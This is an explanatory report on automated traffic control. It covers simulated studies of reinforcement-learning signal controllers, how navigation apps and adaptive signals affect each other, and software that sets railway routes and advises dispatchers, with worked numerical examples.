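Other products make it faster to put a recommended timing plan into use. In May, the Canadian supplier Miovision (2026) announced software that generates plans with a genetic algorithm, which produces many candidates, keeps the best and recombines them. Engineers review a plan and then send it to the controllers remotely, "in only a few clicks". Miovision says agencies often retime their signals only every three to five years. If a plan loses 3% of its value a year, it would lose roughly 15% over five years, so faster retiming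 could help many cities that have no live adaptive control. An engineer still issues the command, but an office with hundreds of plans to approve may check only a sample.

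## Signals that learn their own rules

SCOOT and max-pressure control green lights using rules that engineers wrote. With reinforcement learning, engineers specify what to reward and the system learns the rules through training, so nobody has to write down the best response to every possible mix of queues.

Every measurement in this section comes from simulated traffic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) list several problems that researchers must still solve before such controllers are ready for use on real streets. Probably only a small number already run real signals, but the count is uncertain, partly because the label "AI" also covers controllers that follow written rules.

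### One decision

The designers of a learned controller specify what it observes, which actions it can take and what earns a reward. Kwesiga and colleagues simulate a single junction where the controller observes 18 numbers: the count of vehicles in each of ten lanes, and the seconds of green so far for each of eight phases (zero if the phase is red). It then chooses the next pair of compatible phases. Its reward is minus the total delay of all vehicles at the junction, measured in units of 300 seconds. Other controllers also observe the queues or current phases at neighbouring junctions.

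The policy turns the observation into a probability for each action. It is usually a neural network, in effect a long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

Here is an invented decision, with a simpler reward of minus one for each car waiting when ten seconds are up. The main street has the green and nine cars are waiting on the side street. The policy gives a 60% probability to keeping the main street green and 40% to switching. The critic estimates a total future reward of −60. The software draws at random according to those probabilities, and this time it switches. Ten seconds later, eight cars are waiting across the junction, so the reward is −8, and the critic now estimates −45 for everything that follows. Designers usually discount the future slightly,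 here by 1% per step. The choice therefore compares with the critic's expectation as follows:

−8 + 0.99 × (−45) − (−60) = 7.45

The result is positive, so switching went better than expected and training makes it more likely in similar situations. If the software had kept the main street green and ended up with 11 waiting cars and an estimate of −58, the result would have been −8.42, and training would have made that choice less likely. Proximal policy optimisation, the method Kwesiga and colleagues use, also discourages large changes. With their setting of 20%, raising the 40% beyond 48% in one round of updates brings no further gain.

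They ran this process for 5,000 simulated hours per controller, almost seven months of continuous traffic, although the scores levelled off much earlier. The resulting policy for one junction has roughly 45,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "switch when nine cars are waiting".

### Limits and priorities

Learned controllers normally choose only among phases that are already free of conflicts. Before each decision, the software of Kwesiga and colleagues calculates which phase pairs the minimum green, yellow and all-red periods allow, and reduces the probability of all others to practically zero. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026) leaves the clearance time to the simulator, which inserts two seconds of yellow and all-red whenever the phase changes. The group's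 earlier study of nine junctions modelled on central Athens, *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2025), used five seconds. Learning cannot shorten these periods, and on a real street the conflict monitor would add a separate check.

These limits don't make the policy fair. On a simulated 25-junction grid, Pei and colleagues subtract one point for each queuing vehicle and 0.2 points for each second of waiting, partly so that a few drivers don't wait indefinitely. A lone car that has waited 300 seconds subtracts 61 points. For a simulated network in Monaco, they dropped the waiting term because it made training less stable, so the same car subtracts one point however long it waits. Ten cars that have just stopped on the main street subtract ten, so training does little to make the policy serve the lone driver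 first.

Kwesiga and colleagues found a mild version of this effect. In one test, the learned controller reduced delay for most movements but slightly increased it for two left turns with only 60 cars an hour each. An engineer who objected could change the reward and retrain the controller, or impose a maximum wait on it.

### Junctions that learn together

The usual way to control a city's many junctions is to give each one its own decision-maker, or agent. On the 25-junction grid, each agent chooses among five phases every five seconds. Each round of choices has about 300,000 trillion possible combinations, so nobody can test them all.

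Training makes prediction harder still, because the best action at each junction depends on policies at other junctions that are also changing. Suppose the controller at junction A learns to release cars in long groups because the next junction, B, turns green as they arrive. B's controller is also learning, and it starts giving its side street a longer green because that improves its own score. A's cars now stop at B and may queue back to A, so A's policy is out of date although A itself has not changed. When A adjusts its timing, B's arrivals change too, and B's policy may go out of date in turn.

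One remedy, called centralised training with decentralised execution, is to train the junctions together but let them act separately. During training, a single critic uses information from the whole network to estimate whether a choice at A helps overall traffic, including at B. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each junction acts on its own detector readings and perhaps data from its neighbours.

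Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, measured how the shared critic affects trip times. They simulated five consecutive junctions on Zhongzheng East Road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and compared a controller with a shared critic to one with a separate critic at each junction, giving both the same observations. At peak hour, the average trip took 231 seconds with the shared critic and 298 with separate critics. Outside the peak, it took 124 seconds with the shared critic and 134 with separate critics, which did worse than a fixed timing plan (129 seconds).

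Giving each agent more to observe after training had mixed results. Agents that received data from the whole street were the fastest outside the peak, at 119 seconds, but at peak hour they took 256 seconds, longer than agents with data only from their neighbours.

Policies can stay fixed once they are in use. Pei and colleagues, for example, keep theirs fixed throughout evaluation, so the same observation always produces the same probabilities. But the way 25 fixed policies interact is still hard to predict. A system that kept learning while in use would also change from week to week, so an operator's experience of it would go out of date.

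### Traffic that training left out

If demand in the simulator never varies, a policy can score well by memorising a timetable but do poorly once traffic changes. Huang and colleagues give the example of a policy that learns to switch the signal after 15 seconds and hardly reacts to the cars.

To prevent it, they randomly varied the share of cars making each turn during training. They trained only on peak traffic of about 4,800 vehicles an hour and then tested at about 1,800. In the lighter traffic, agents with neighbours' data averaged 130 seconds per trip when trained without the variation, slightly worse than the fixed plan, and 124 seconds when trained with it, about two seconds better than max-pressure. The learned controller beat max-pressure by much more at peak hour, 231 seconds against 266, but it had trained on that traffic.

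Kwesiga and colleagues used a harder baseline at their single junction. They compared learned controllers with actuated control whose timings were optimised separately for each test pattern, so the conventional signal was in effect tuned in advance to the traffic. They trained one learned controller on a single demand pattern and another on three. On the familiar pattern, both beat the baseline for every movement, by 11% to 32%. On the least similar pattern, the controller trained on one pattern caused more delay than the baseline for eastbound traffic, both straight ahead and turning left. The controller trained on three still beat the baseline for most movements.

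That is good evidence for varied training, but the second controller also had an easier test. On the dissimilarity measure that Kwesiga and colleagues use, where zero means identical, the test pattern scored 0.603 against the first controller's only training pattern and 0.349 against the closest of the second controller's three. Variety therefore helped at least partly because it included traffic more like the test pattern. The test also stopped at about 105% of the junction's capacity, because in heavier traffic most greens reach their maximum length and every controller behaves much like a timetable. We therefore learn little from it about how the controllers would handle a street that is already jammed.

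Pei and colleagues searched for conditions that cause jams. They trained four types of learned controller on 11 demand patterns in the simulated 30-junction Monaco network. Then they added an opponent, a program rewarded when cars wait. Every ten simulated minutes, it mixed the 11 patterns in proportions likely to cause delays, and the signal controllers trained again under those conditions.

For the controller based on proximal policy optimisation, the average number of queuing vehicles fell from 64 to 16, and on its worst pattern from 215 to 55. All four controller types also improved on a twelfth pattern, which was taken from real demand in Monaco and not used in training.

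The size of these gains is hard to interpret. Pei and colleagues compare the retrained controllers only with their earlier versions, not with SCOOT or even a timetable. Retraining also more than doubled the controllers' total practice, so some of the improvement may come from practice alone. Pei and colleagues plan to test longer ordinary training and established adaptive systems, and they say the largest percentage gains in speed are mostly an artefact of very low starting speeds.

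The jams before retraining are more informative because the first round of training had included all 11 patterns. On one of them, a controller still let average speed fall to 0.38 metres a second, about a third of walking pace. Average queues on the same streets also differed more than sixfold between the four types of controller, so a city that knew only that it was buying "reinforcement learning" would have known very little about how the system would perform.

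### Lanes that look empty

When a detector breaks, a learned signal controller may not recognize the failure. *HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a lane with missing data by setting its vehicle counts to zero for one simulated hour. If 12 cars are waiting in that lane, the policy receives the same counts as for an empty lane. The queue can then grow without directly prompting the policy to give it a green light.

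They tested this on two networks with the layouts of real districts in Hangzhou, one with nine junctions and one with 16. The demand was artificial, with trips starting and ending at random points on the edges of the network. The average trip times below are in seconds and are for the nine-junction network in heavy traffic. "Failed" means that training never settled on a usable policy.

| Controller | No lanes missing | 10% missing | 20% missing | 30% missing | 40% missing |
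|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 212 | 212 | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| One learned policy shared by all junctions | 190 | 228 | 288 | Failed | Failed |
| Shared policy with a pressure-based reward | 192 | 232 | 276 | Failed | Failed |
| HALight | 189 | 200 | 199 | 208 | 208 |

With complete data, every learned controller in the table beat fixed timing by about 20 seconds. With data missing from one lane in ten, both shared policies were slower than fixed timing, which uses no detectors and so is unaffected when they fail. HALight stayed slightly faster than fixed timing even with data missing from 40% of lanes. It gives each junction its own policy, a memory of earlier observations, and messages from adjacent junctions, which can warn it that a group of cars is coming. However, this means each junction also relies on its communication links.

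These figures could overstate the benefits of learned control. Lanes were missing from the data during training as well as testing, and a policy trained on complete data might cope worse if a detector failed. The simulator also had no yellow phase, so switching lost no time. With a decision every ten seconds and five seconds of clearance, as in the earlier street example, a real signal that switched every time would lose half its green time. Fixed timing is also the only conventional controller in the comparison. A fair test would include one like SCOOT, which can replace a faulty detector's readings with historical data.

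A practical fix would be to tell the controller which readings are missing, and to return the junction to a stored plan when too many are missing. This works only if a person or another program identifies the failed detector.

### One simulator stands in for the street

A controller can also fail even with perfect data, because real vehicles move differently from simulated ones. Researchers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Measuring it properly requires testing a learned policy on real drivers, so in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) used a second simulator instead. They trained controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and moved them to another, SUMO, where cars accelerated and braked more gently and took longer to set off, as they might in rain or snow.

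On a street with three junctions, the average trip took about 121 seconds in the training simulator. After the move, it took 310 seconds in simulated rain and 473 in snow. On a grid of 16 junctions, the average trip rose from about 327 seconds to 486 in rain and 593 in snow.

Some of the added travel time comes from cars accelerating slowly, which would lengthen trips under any signals. The study did not test a timetable or an actuated controller in the same rain, so it doesn't show how much longer those trips would be. It does show that a travel time from the training simulator can be a very poor forecast.

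Turnau and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap. They used data from the "real" environment to train a model that predicts what a signal change would do there. A second model then finds the action that would produce the same effect in the training simulator. For example, if a green clears eight cars in dry weather but only five in rain, the method would substitute an action that clears about five, and the policy would learn from the more realistic result.

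On the three-junction street, this cut the average trip in rain from 310 to 263 seconds, closing about a quarter of the gap. In snow it closed only about 5%. Turnau and colleagues report the best of many training rounds, chosen by performance in the environment that stands in for the street. Both figures therefore somewhat overstate what a city could expect, since it could hardly test hundreds of versions on its drivers to find the best one.

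A trial at live junctions in Australia, announced in August 2026, could supply evidence that testing in a second simulator cannot, especially if the published results include a comparison with the signal timing it replaces.

### Language models at the junction

Some researchers have tried to control signals with large language models, the software behind chatbots. *LATS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that turn live traffic conditions into a written prompt and ask the model for a decision. In principle, such a model could take account of things that vehicle counts leave out, such as a burst water main or a procession.

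Zhang and colleagues think that using a language model to control signals directly is risky, because language models sometimes invent facts and take longer to respond as prompts get longer. In their simulated Monaco network, signals at 28 junctions each make a decision every ten seconds, or 10,080 decisions an hour in total. If one in a thousand rested on an invented fact, the network would make about ten such decisions every hour. The model would also have to produce each answer on time.

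They therefore use the language model only during training. It produces numerical descriptions of each junction's layout and traffic, and a much smaller network learns to imitate them. The small network then helps the signal controller without the language model. They report better results in simulation than with ordinary learned controllers or with language models alone. Operators may care more that an outage at the language model's provider would not affect the signals, since the finished controller never contacts the model.

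A much bolder but unverified claim is that Traffic-R1, another controller based on a language model, already runs live signals and has reduced operators' workload. A useful check would cover how many signals it runs and what the operators stopped doing. Operators may have less work because the software handles routine changes well, or simply because they look at the signals less often.

A language model can also give a reason for its choice in plain words, but this doesn't by itself answer the complaint that learned controllers are opaque, because the stated reason may not be what caused the decision. If the stated reason is a long queue on the side street, an engineer would still have to change the queue and see whether the decision changed.

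### Can an engineer predict a learned signal?

The objection that nobody can tell what a learned policy will do next is partly valid for single decisions. A max-pressure decision is easy to check from the queue lengths, but there is no comparable way to check one computed from 45,000 weights.

Looking inside the software helps only a little. HALight's messages between junctions consist of eight numbers between zero and one. Hu and colleagues call these messages interpretable, but the numbers have no labels, so an engineer who intercepted 0.7 and 0.2 would not know what they meant. The system also calculates how much weight to give each neighbour's information. These weights could show which direction influenced a decision, but not why.

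Simple formulas are easier to read but not necessarily safe. One of the four controllers that Pei and colleagues tested uses linear regression, which gives each input a single weight that an engineer can inspect. This was the controller that slowed Monaco's traffic to 0.38 metres a second. After retraining, it still left an average of 26 vehicles queuing, compared with 14 to 16 for the three neural networks. An engineer could have read every weight and still not foreseen the jam, because it came from the interaction of 30 junctions.

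Limits on what the policy may do seem more useful to me than explanations of its choices. Huang and colleagues keep the phases in a fixed order and let each green change by at most eight seconds from one cycle to the next, within a minimum and a maximum. If the main street had 47 seconds of green last cycle, it will have between 39 and 55 this cycle, and an operator can know that without understanding the policy's weights. The green could still drift by 40 seconds over five cycles, so the minimum and maximum matter too.

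The cap doesn't seem to slow traffic much. When Huang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 27 seconds, the average trip at peak hour took 234 seconds, slightly longer than the 231 with the eight-second cap. They studied only one street and didn't test the same controller with complete freedom to choose its phases. Still, the result suggests that a city can keep a signal's next change within a known range without losing much performance.

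Predicting how the whole network will behave takes a simulation. Engineers can run a fixed policy through tomorrow's expected traffic, a stadium crowd or a closed bridge before it controls any real lights. They could also use an opponent like the one in Monaco to search for traffic that defeats the policy, and give operators a list of patterns to watch for. Any error in the simulator carries over into these previews. A preview that predicted a 121-second trip on the three-junction street would have been badly wrong in the rain, though engineers could have learned more by simulating rain too.

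None of these studies reports the most direct test, which is to show traffic engineers a set of queues, ask them what the signal will do next, and count how often they are right. Running the same test on SCOOT would show how much predictability a city could lose.

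## Navigation apps and fleet routing as a second controller

Traffic signals set how long each street gets a green light, and navigation apps influence how many cars use it. Google Maps has more than two billion monthly users, according to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023). When an app sends drivers down a different street, adaptive signals detect the extra cars and give that street more green time. Traffic there speeds up, and the app may then send more drivers. The city controls the signals and a private company controls the app, but no one controls how the two interact.

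### When the fastest route slows everyone

In a user equilibrium, no driver can shorten their trip by changing only their own route. The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers. The two can differ because drivers choose routes by their own travel time and ignore the delay they cause others on busy roads. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that, for this reason, a new road can make every trip longer.

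Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a bridge that takes one minute to cross for every 100 cars using it, then continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of road in reverse order. Drivers split evenly, so each bridge carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

The city then opens a link from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one that takes no time to drive. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a bridge takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. Every driver therefore uses both bridges, and the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Anyone who returned to an old route would need 85 minutes.

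In the system optimum, 500 drivers take the link and 1,750 stay on each old route. Each bridge then carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes to cross. The trip takes 45 minutes for the 500 drivers on the link and 67.5 for everyone else, an average of 64.7. This pattern is hard to maintain, because an app that gives each user the fastest route would send the other 3,500 drivers over the link too.

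Commuters can reach a user equilibrium without an app by trying different routes for a few weeks. Apps speed this up and also show short cuts to drivers who don't know the area. Smith (2009), in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks*, cites a proof that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, as they do here, total travel time at user equilibrium is at most a third above the optimum. Signals that respond to traffic can do more harm, because they change how much each road can carry.

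### The loop between signals and routes

Smith credits the traffic researcher Richard Allsop with first stating, in the 1970s, that engineers need to consider route choice when they optimise signals. In Smith's example, two routes meet at one signal. Route 1 is short and narrow, and route 2 is longer but twice as wide. More drivers use route 1 and wait longer there, so a signal that minimises delay for the cars present gives that route more green time. Route 1 becomes faster, a few drivers switch to it, and the signal gives it still more green time. Each step would reduce total delay if drivers kept to their routes. In the end route 1 has all the traffic and all the green time, and the network can carry only half of what it could with everyone on route 2.

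The argument holds at almost any speed of adjustment. Small steps like SCOOT's would slow the slide and give an operator longer to notice it, but would not reverse it. Real controllers keep a minimum green time for each phase, so route 2 would not lose all its green time.

Whether the loop settles depends partly on how much traffic there is. Smith and Mounce (2011), in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, analyse two identical routes at a signal that divides green in proportion to flow. The average wait at the signal on one of the routes is then

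d = B × T / [s × (s − T) × X]

where T is the total traffic in cars per minute, s is the flow a route could discharge under constant green, X is the route's share of the traffic and B is a constant, 0.45 in a standard delay formula. Because X is in the denominator, the busier route has the shorter wait, which attracts more drivers. Crowding pushes the other way: each extra car per minute adds A minutes to the drive along a route. An even split is stable as long as

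T < s − 4B/(A × s)

If s is 30 cars a minute and A is 0.01, both invented values, the threshold is 24 cars a minute. At 18 cars a minute, an even split recovers from small disturbances, but if a closure pushes more than about 85% of cars onto one route, the loop sends the rest there too. Above 24, a slight imbalance grows until nearly all cars are on one route. An operator who saw traffic rise from 23 to 25 cars a minute would have little reason to expect one of two equally busy streets to empty.

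Oscillation has a different cause. It occurs when too many drivers switch routes at once. Suppose 1,000 cars share two routes that each take 10 + (cars/100) minutes. With 600 on one and 400 on the other, the trips take 16 and 14 minutes. If all 600 switch, the times become 10 and 20 minutes, so at the next update all 1,000 switch to the empty route, and the cycle repeats. If only 60 switch, and fewer each time as the gap narrows, the split settles near 500 each. Smith and Mounce consider mass switching unrealistic for ordinary drivers, but a large fleet under one routing program could do it unless the operator staggered the changes.

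Smith's remedy is a signal rule called P0, which accounts for how drivers will respond. It sets the green times so that s₁ × d₁ = s₂ × d₂, where s is each route's flow under constant green and d is the wait per car. In the example of the wide and narrow routes, cars on the narrow route wait twice as long. As traffic grows, this extra wait pushes drivers onto the wide route. The drivers who wait longer might well complain, but the network keeps its full capacity.

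*Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability* (Smith, Liu and Mounce, 2015) proves that P0 and day-to-day route switching form a stable loop in a model without explicit queues. It also describes a one-junction network where modified versions of max-pressure let queues grow indefinitely once drivers choose their own routes, even though the network could carry the demand. Varaiya's guarantee for max-pressure doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that turning shares stay fixed. However, *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail* (Smith, Viti and colleagues) reports that P0 may not maximise capacity once queues take up road space.

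*A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) simulates 60 days of retiming in which demand responds to the signals. It sets a more modest goal, counting the system as stable if the daily changes in demand and signal timings stay within bounds.

These studies all use mathematics and simulation, and none measures the loop on a street with a live app and adaptive signals. Engineers may rarely look for it. Meneguzzer (1997), in *Review of models combining traffic assignment and signal control*, observed that everyday traffic engineering usually disregarded the interaction.

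### Side streets, main roads and total delay

In Piscataway, New Jersey, officials say apps send drivers heading for a motorway through a residential neighbourhood to save a few minutes at rush hour. In CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood*, one resident says a neighbour waited more than 20 minutes to leave her driveway. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes similar complaints in several French towns. These reports show that residents have a problem, but they don't show how much of the traffic would have come without an app.

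A small share of drivers using navigation apps may be enough to fill side roads. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes a simulation of the I-210 freeway corridor in California. With no app users, most drivers stayed on the slow freeway while nearby surface roads ran faster. As app use rose to around 17%, traffic moved to those roads until travel times were equal.

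*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite shift in citywide simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. The simulations varied the share of drivers following routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom, from zero to 100%. When that share was below a threshold of 25% to 50%, depending on the city and service, drivers used slightly more of the street network than without apps. When all drivers followed the routes, they used 4% to 14% less of it. Traffic concentrated on highways and main roads, whose share of carbon dioxide emissions in Florence rose from 18% to 36%.

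In heavy traffic, full adoption of Google Maps or TomTom cut total emissions in Milan by 19% to 22%, whereas high adoption of Bing Maps raised them in Rome by as much as 9%. Rome's main roads were already heavily used, so they had less room for extra cars. The study used routes for typical traffic conditions, so it doesn't cover diversions around a crash. Drivers can also shift to main roads overall while a few short cuts like Piscataway's still carry heavy traffic.

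Toso and colleagues identify another way for apps to waste road space. In an invented case based on their model, 3,000 cars an hour arrive at a fork where each branch can carry 1,800. The shorter branch is faster even when full, so apps direct 2,200 cars an hour to it. Each hour, 400 of them get stuck on the approach road, while the other branch carries 800 and is less than half full. The apps' comparison of the branches leaves out the wait on the approach road, so their recommendation doesn't change. In the model, efficiency is likely to fall when a high share of drivers use apps and follow the advice closely.

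### The case for live routing

Live routing can also prevent a jam, especially after a crash or breakdown. Suppose a stalled van cuts the capacity of the main street in the earlier example from 900 cars an hour to 450, while 850 an hour arrive. The queue grows by 400 cars an hour and reaches the previous junction in under nine minutes, perhaps before an operator has confirmed the cause. If apps divert 400 cars an hour to streets with spare capacity, the queue doesn't grow.

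Google's research suggests that navigation apps save their users time in ordinary traffic. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated Salt Lake City and estimated that users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and 12.5% when the app changed their route. This is a company study of pandemic-era traffic, and it reports savings only for the app's users, so it leaves open how other drivers were affected.

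A field experiment in ten large US cities is better evidence because it measured traffic on real streets, including drivers who don't use the app. Over six months, Google Maps steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city on some days and used its normal routing on others. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports that this changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose slightly, by about 2% on the targeted segments and about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars.

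The experiment also shows that a private company can redistribute a city's traffic on purpose and measure the result. Arora and Kreidieh mention no role for the city governments. Unless Google told them, traffic engineers could not have known which days used the altered routing, although the changes were probably too small for them to notice.

### Fleets that follow instructions

Coordinated routing is more practical with driverless taxis than with navigation apps, because a driverless taxi goes where its operator's software sends it, while app users can ignore a recommended route. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González calculate that drivers would collectively save significant time even if a central router gave only moderate weight to the common good.

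A company still has to persuade customers to accept slower trips for the benefit of others. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) models a fleet that promises every customer the average travel time of the system optimum and assigns routes at random in the proportions that optimum requires. In Braess's network, the fleet would promise 64.7 minutes, and one customer in eight would get the 45-minute trip. The fleet can keep its promise only if it carries all the traffic, because drivers outside it would keep taking the link and slowing both bridges.

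An app could adjust the travel times it displays. In a model from *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026), accurate times can leave a road congested, while altered ones keep traffic flowing freely. The altered times may not match what drivers experience, so drivers could stop trusting the app.

Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) cites evidence that empty driving by existing ride services can worsen congestion. But in the Manhattan model of *Routing Autonomous Vehicles in Congested Transportation Networks* (2016), adding empty trips changed travel times by only about 2%. That model routes the fleet to avoid congestion wherever possible, which a company competing on pick-up times might not do.

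Fleets could give cities useful data in return for using their streets. *RoboSense* (2026) simulates robotaxis as moving traffic sensors when they make up 2%, 5% or 10% of traffic. Small detours let them cover more streets, but long ones slow the fleet and reduce the information it gathers. The simulation leaves out passenger pickups and drop-offs.

### What a city can do about routing

A city can change the data that navigation apps use by changing its roads. Berkeley, California, placed giant flowerpots in junctions to slow cars. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the lower speeds feed into navigation apps and make those streets less attractive as short cuts. The flowerpots also slow residents, and changing the roads doesn't always work. The Drive's *Communities Are Telling Waze to Stop Sending Traffic Through Them* reports that signs, temporary barricades and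 speed bumps brought no improvement in Southern Shores, North Carolina, so officials turned to the app company Waze.

Closures and turn bans are more direct. The Dutch municipality of Altena decided to close roads in four villages to through traffic during the morning peak, according to Joop's *Gps-navigatie maakt wegen en straten onveiliger, jaagt overheid op kosten*. Piscataway may ban some left turns, but its mayor worries about moving the problem to another neighbourhood. He also says state officials contacted app companies such as Waze without success.

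An app can route around a restriction only if the restriction is in its data. A city can publish closures as a data feed that apps read automatically, but publishing it doesn't oblige companies to use it. For streets closed to lorries, US government advice in *How to Report Residential Truck Traffic Due to Improper Route Suggestions* is to report the problem to each map provider separately.

Tolls work even on drivers who don't use an app. In Braess's network, the system optimum can be reached by setting the toll on the link at what drivers would pay to save 22.5 minutes, because the 45-minute trip is then no more attractive than the 67.5-minute ones. Real cities don't know the right price in advance, but *Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users* (2021) shows in theory that adjusting tolls each day to the observed traffic can lead towards an efficient pattern. There is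 weak real-world evidence from New York, where congestion stayed flat while it rose in 88% of the 290 US cities in a 2025 survey. ITS Digest's *INRIX* (2026) names the city's new congestion charge as a likely factor.

A geofence, a boundary set in the routing software, can keep a whole robotaxi fleet out of an area. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* models an operator that chooses which roads its cars use, so a city with no legal say over that choice would have to negotiate with the operator.

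The city can also use its own signals to discourage short cuts. If engineers cap the green time for a residential short cut, the green no longer gets longer when more cars arrive. Delays then grow with traffic, which should lead apps that measure those delays to send fewer drivers. Until that happens, residents get no benefit from the cap and have to wait at the same red light as everyone else.

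## Software that sets railway routes and reschedules trains

Railway control rooms have more direct power over traffic than a city has over its streets, because a train must follow the route set by the points, while a driver can ignore a navigation app. This holds as long as the people in the control rooms still decide how the points move.

To get a train through a junction, a person or program must request a route, the interlocking must check that it is safe, and, when two trains need the same track, someone must decide which goes first. Interlockings have done these checks since the 1800s, and software has requested routes for decades. People still make most decisions about train order, and most of the new research is about those decisions.

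### Software has moved points since the 1980s

At a modern British workstation, a signaller requests a route by clicking the signal where it starts and then the signal where it ends. Automatic route setting makes the same request without the clicks, according to Open Rail Data Wiki's *Route setting*. The software looks up an approaching train in a stored timetable, finds that it is due at, for example, platform 2, and requests a route there from the interlocking.

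In 1981, British Rail's research division set out the requirements for a laboratory version of automatic route setting and proposed a prototype for the Brighton line (Annis, 1981, *Automatic route setting requirements specification (TM-SE-7)*). The technology entered service in about 1989, and 11 British signalling centres had it by 2010 (Balfe, 2010, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*). It reached the control centre at Three Bridges, on the Brighton line, in December 2022 (Rail UK, *Better together… collaboration keeps the wheels turning… signalling success*). Automatic route setting has therefore moved points on British main lines without a person approving each movement for more than 35 years.

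Automatic route setting also uses fixed rules to settle some conflicts between late trains. Balfe found that it did this poorly, particularly during disruption, and that signallers then took over. Engineers disagree about how clever it is. A former president of their professional institution started a fierce dispute in 2013 by writing that existing British systems contained little real "intelligence", according to Modern Railways' *Informed Sources*.

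*D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano, 2025) distinguishes automatic systems, which follow rules that people set in advance, from autonomous ones, which receive only a goal, keep learning how to reach it, and need not let anyone override them. By that standard, it describes the systems now under consideration as "at best" highly automated. Its own proposal for autonomous route setting is a concept study with a laboratory demonstration planned.

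### Two late trains and one track

Suppose a freight train and an express approach opposite ends of a single-track section. The freight train is 3 minutes late, arrives at 12:00 and needs 10 minutes to get through. The express is 5 minutes late, arrives at 12:02 and needs 4 minutes.

If the freight train goes first, it clears the section at 12:10 and the express waits 8 minutes. If the express goes first, it clears at 12:06 and the freight train waits 6 minutes. (This ignores the short time the interlocking needs to change the route.)

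| Order | Freight train's delay | Express's delay | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train first | 3 minutes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Express first | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

Holding the freight train, which arrived first, saves 2 minutes overall, but only if the forecast is right. If the express loses another 2 minutes on the way and arrives at 12:04, it would wait 6 minutes behind the freight train, while the freight train would wait 8 minutes for the express, so the freight train should go first.

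The answer also depends on how much weight each train's delay gets, which someone has to decide before software can do the arithmetic. If the railway counts a minute of freight delay as half a minute, the freight train's 8 minutes count as 4, and the express should go first after all.

Two trains can use a shared section of track in two orders, three trains in six, and ten trains in 3,628,800. If each of the ten can also use either of two platforms, there are about 3.7 billion combinations. A real area has many shared sections, and the order at one affects when trains reach the next.

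Optimisation software can rule out plans without checking each one. If it can prove that every plan with the freight train first is worse than a plan it has already found, it discards them all at once. The time needed can still grow very quickly as trains are added, so dispatching software has to limit the area it covers, accept an imperfect plan, or both.

### A German assistant that makes recommendations

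DB InfraGO, which manages Deutsche Bahn's tracks, is piloting an optimiser called ADA-PMB to advise its dispatchers. It starts from a snapshot of the trains, the tracks and the routes already set, and lists the paths and speeds open to each train. A commercial solver then looks for the combination with the least delay at the trains' scheduled stops, taking account of each train's priority. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, report that the solver has 60 seconds to find a plan, which often needs to cover only the next 20 minutes.

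The program uses a plan only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible. For example, it would accept a plan with 100 minutes of delay if the solver had proved that no plan can have less than 92. A dispatcher working from experience has no way to measure how close a plan is to the best possible.

Machine learning has a small role. It predicts likely speeds for some trains to suggest where the solver should start its search. The solver can discard these predictions, so a bad one mainly wastes time. Zieger and Richta rejected a purely learned system partly because DB InfraGO must treat competing train companies equally. With a learned system, it would be hard to explain why one company's train waited for another's.

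People still give every command. A recommendation appears in a separate window beside the main control system. The dispatcher reads it, finds the trains on the main display and, if the recommendation seems reasonable, phones the local signal setter, who carries it out. Zieger and Richta say this procedure leaves some recommendations unused, especially in the stressful periods with many conflicts that the assistant is meant for. In the example above, a two-minute change reversed the best order, and a minute of computing followed by a phone call could easily take that long.

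The pilot covers six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. Two have only urban trains, and the other four also have local, long-distance and freight traffic. Zieger and Richta report plenty of positive feedback and some criticism, but no delay figures and no comparison with dispatchers working without the tool. The pilot therefore shows that the program can run alongside real operations, but does not yet show that the program makes trains more punctual.

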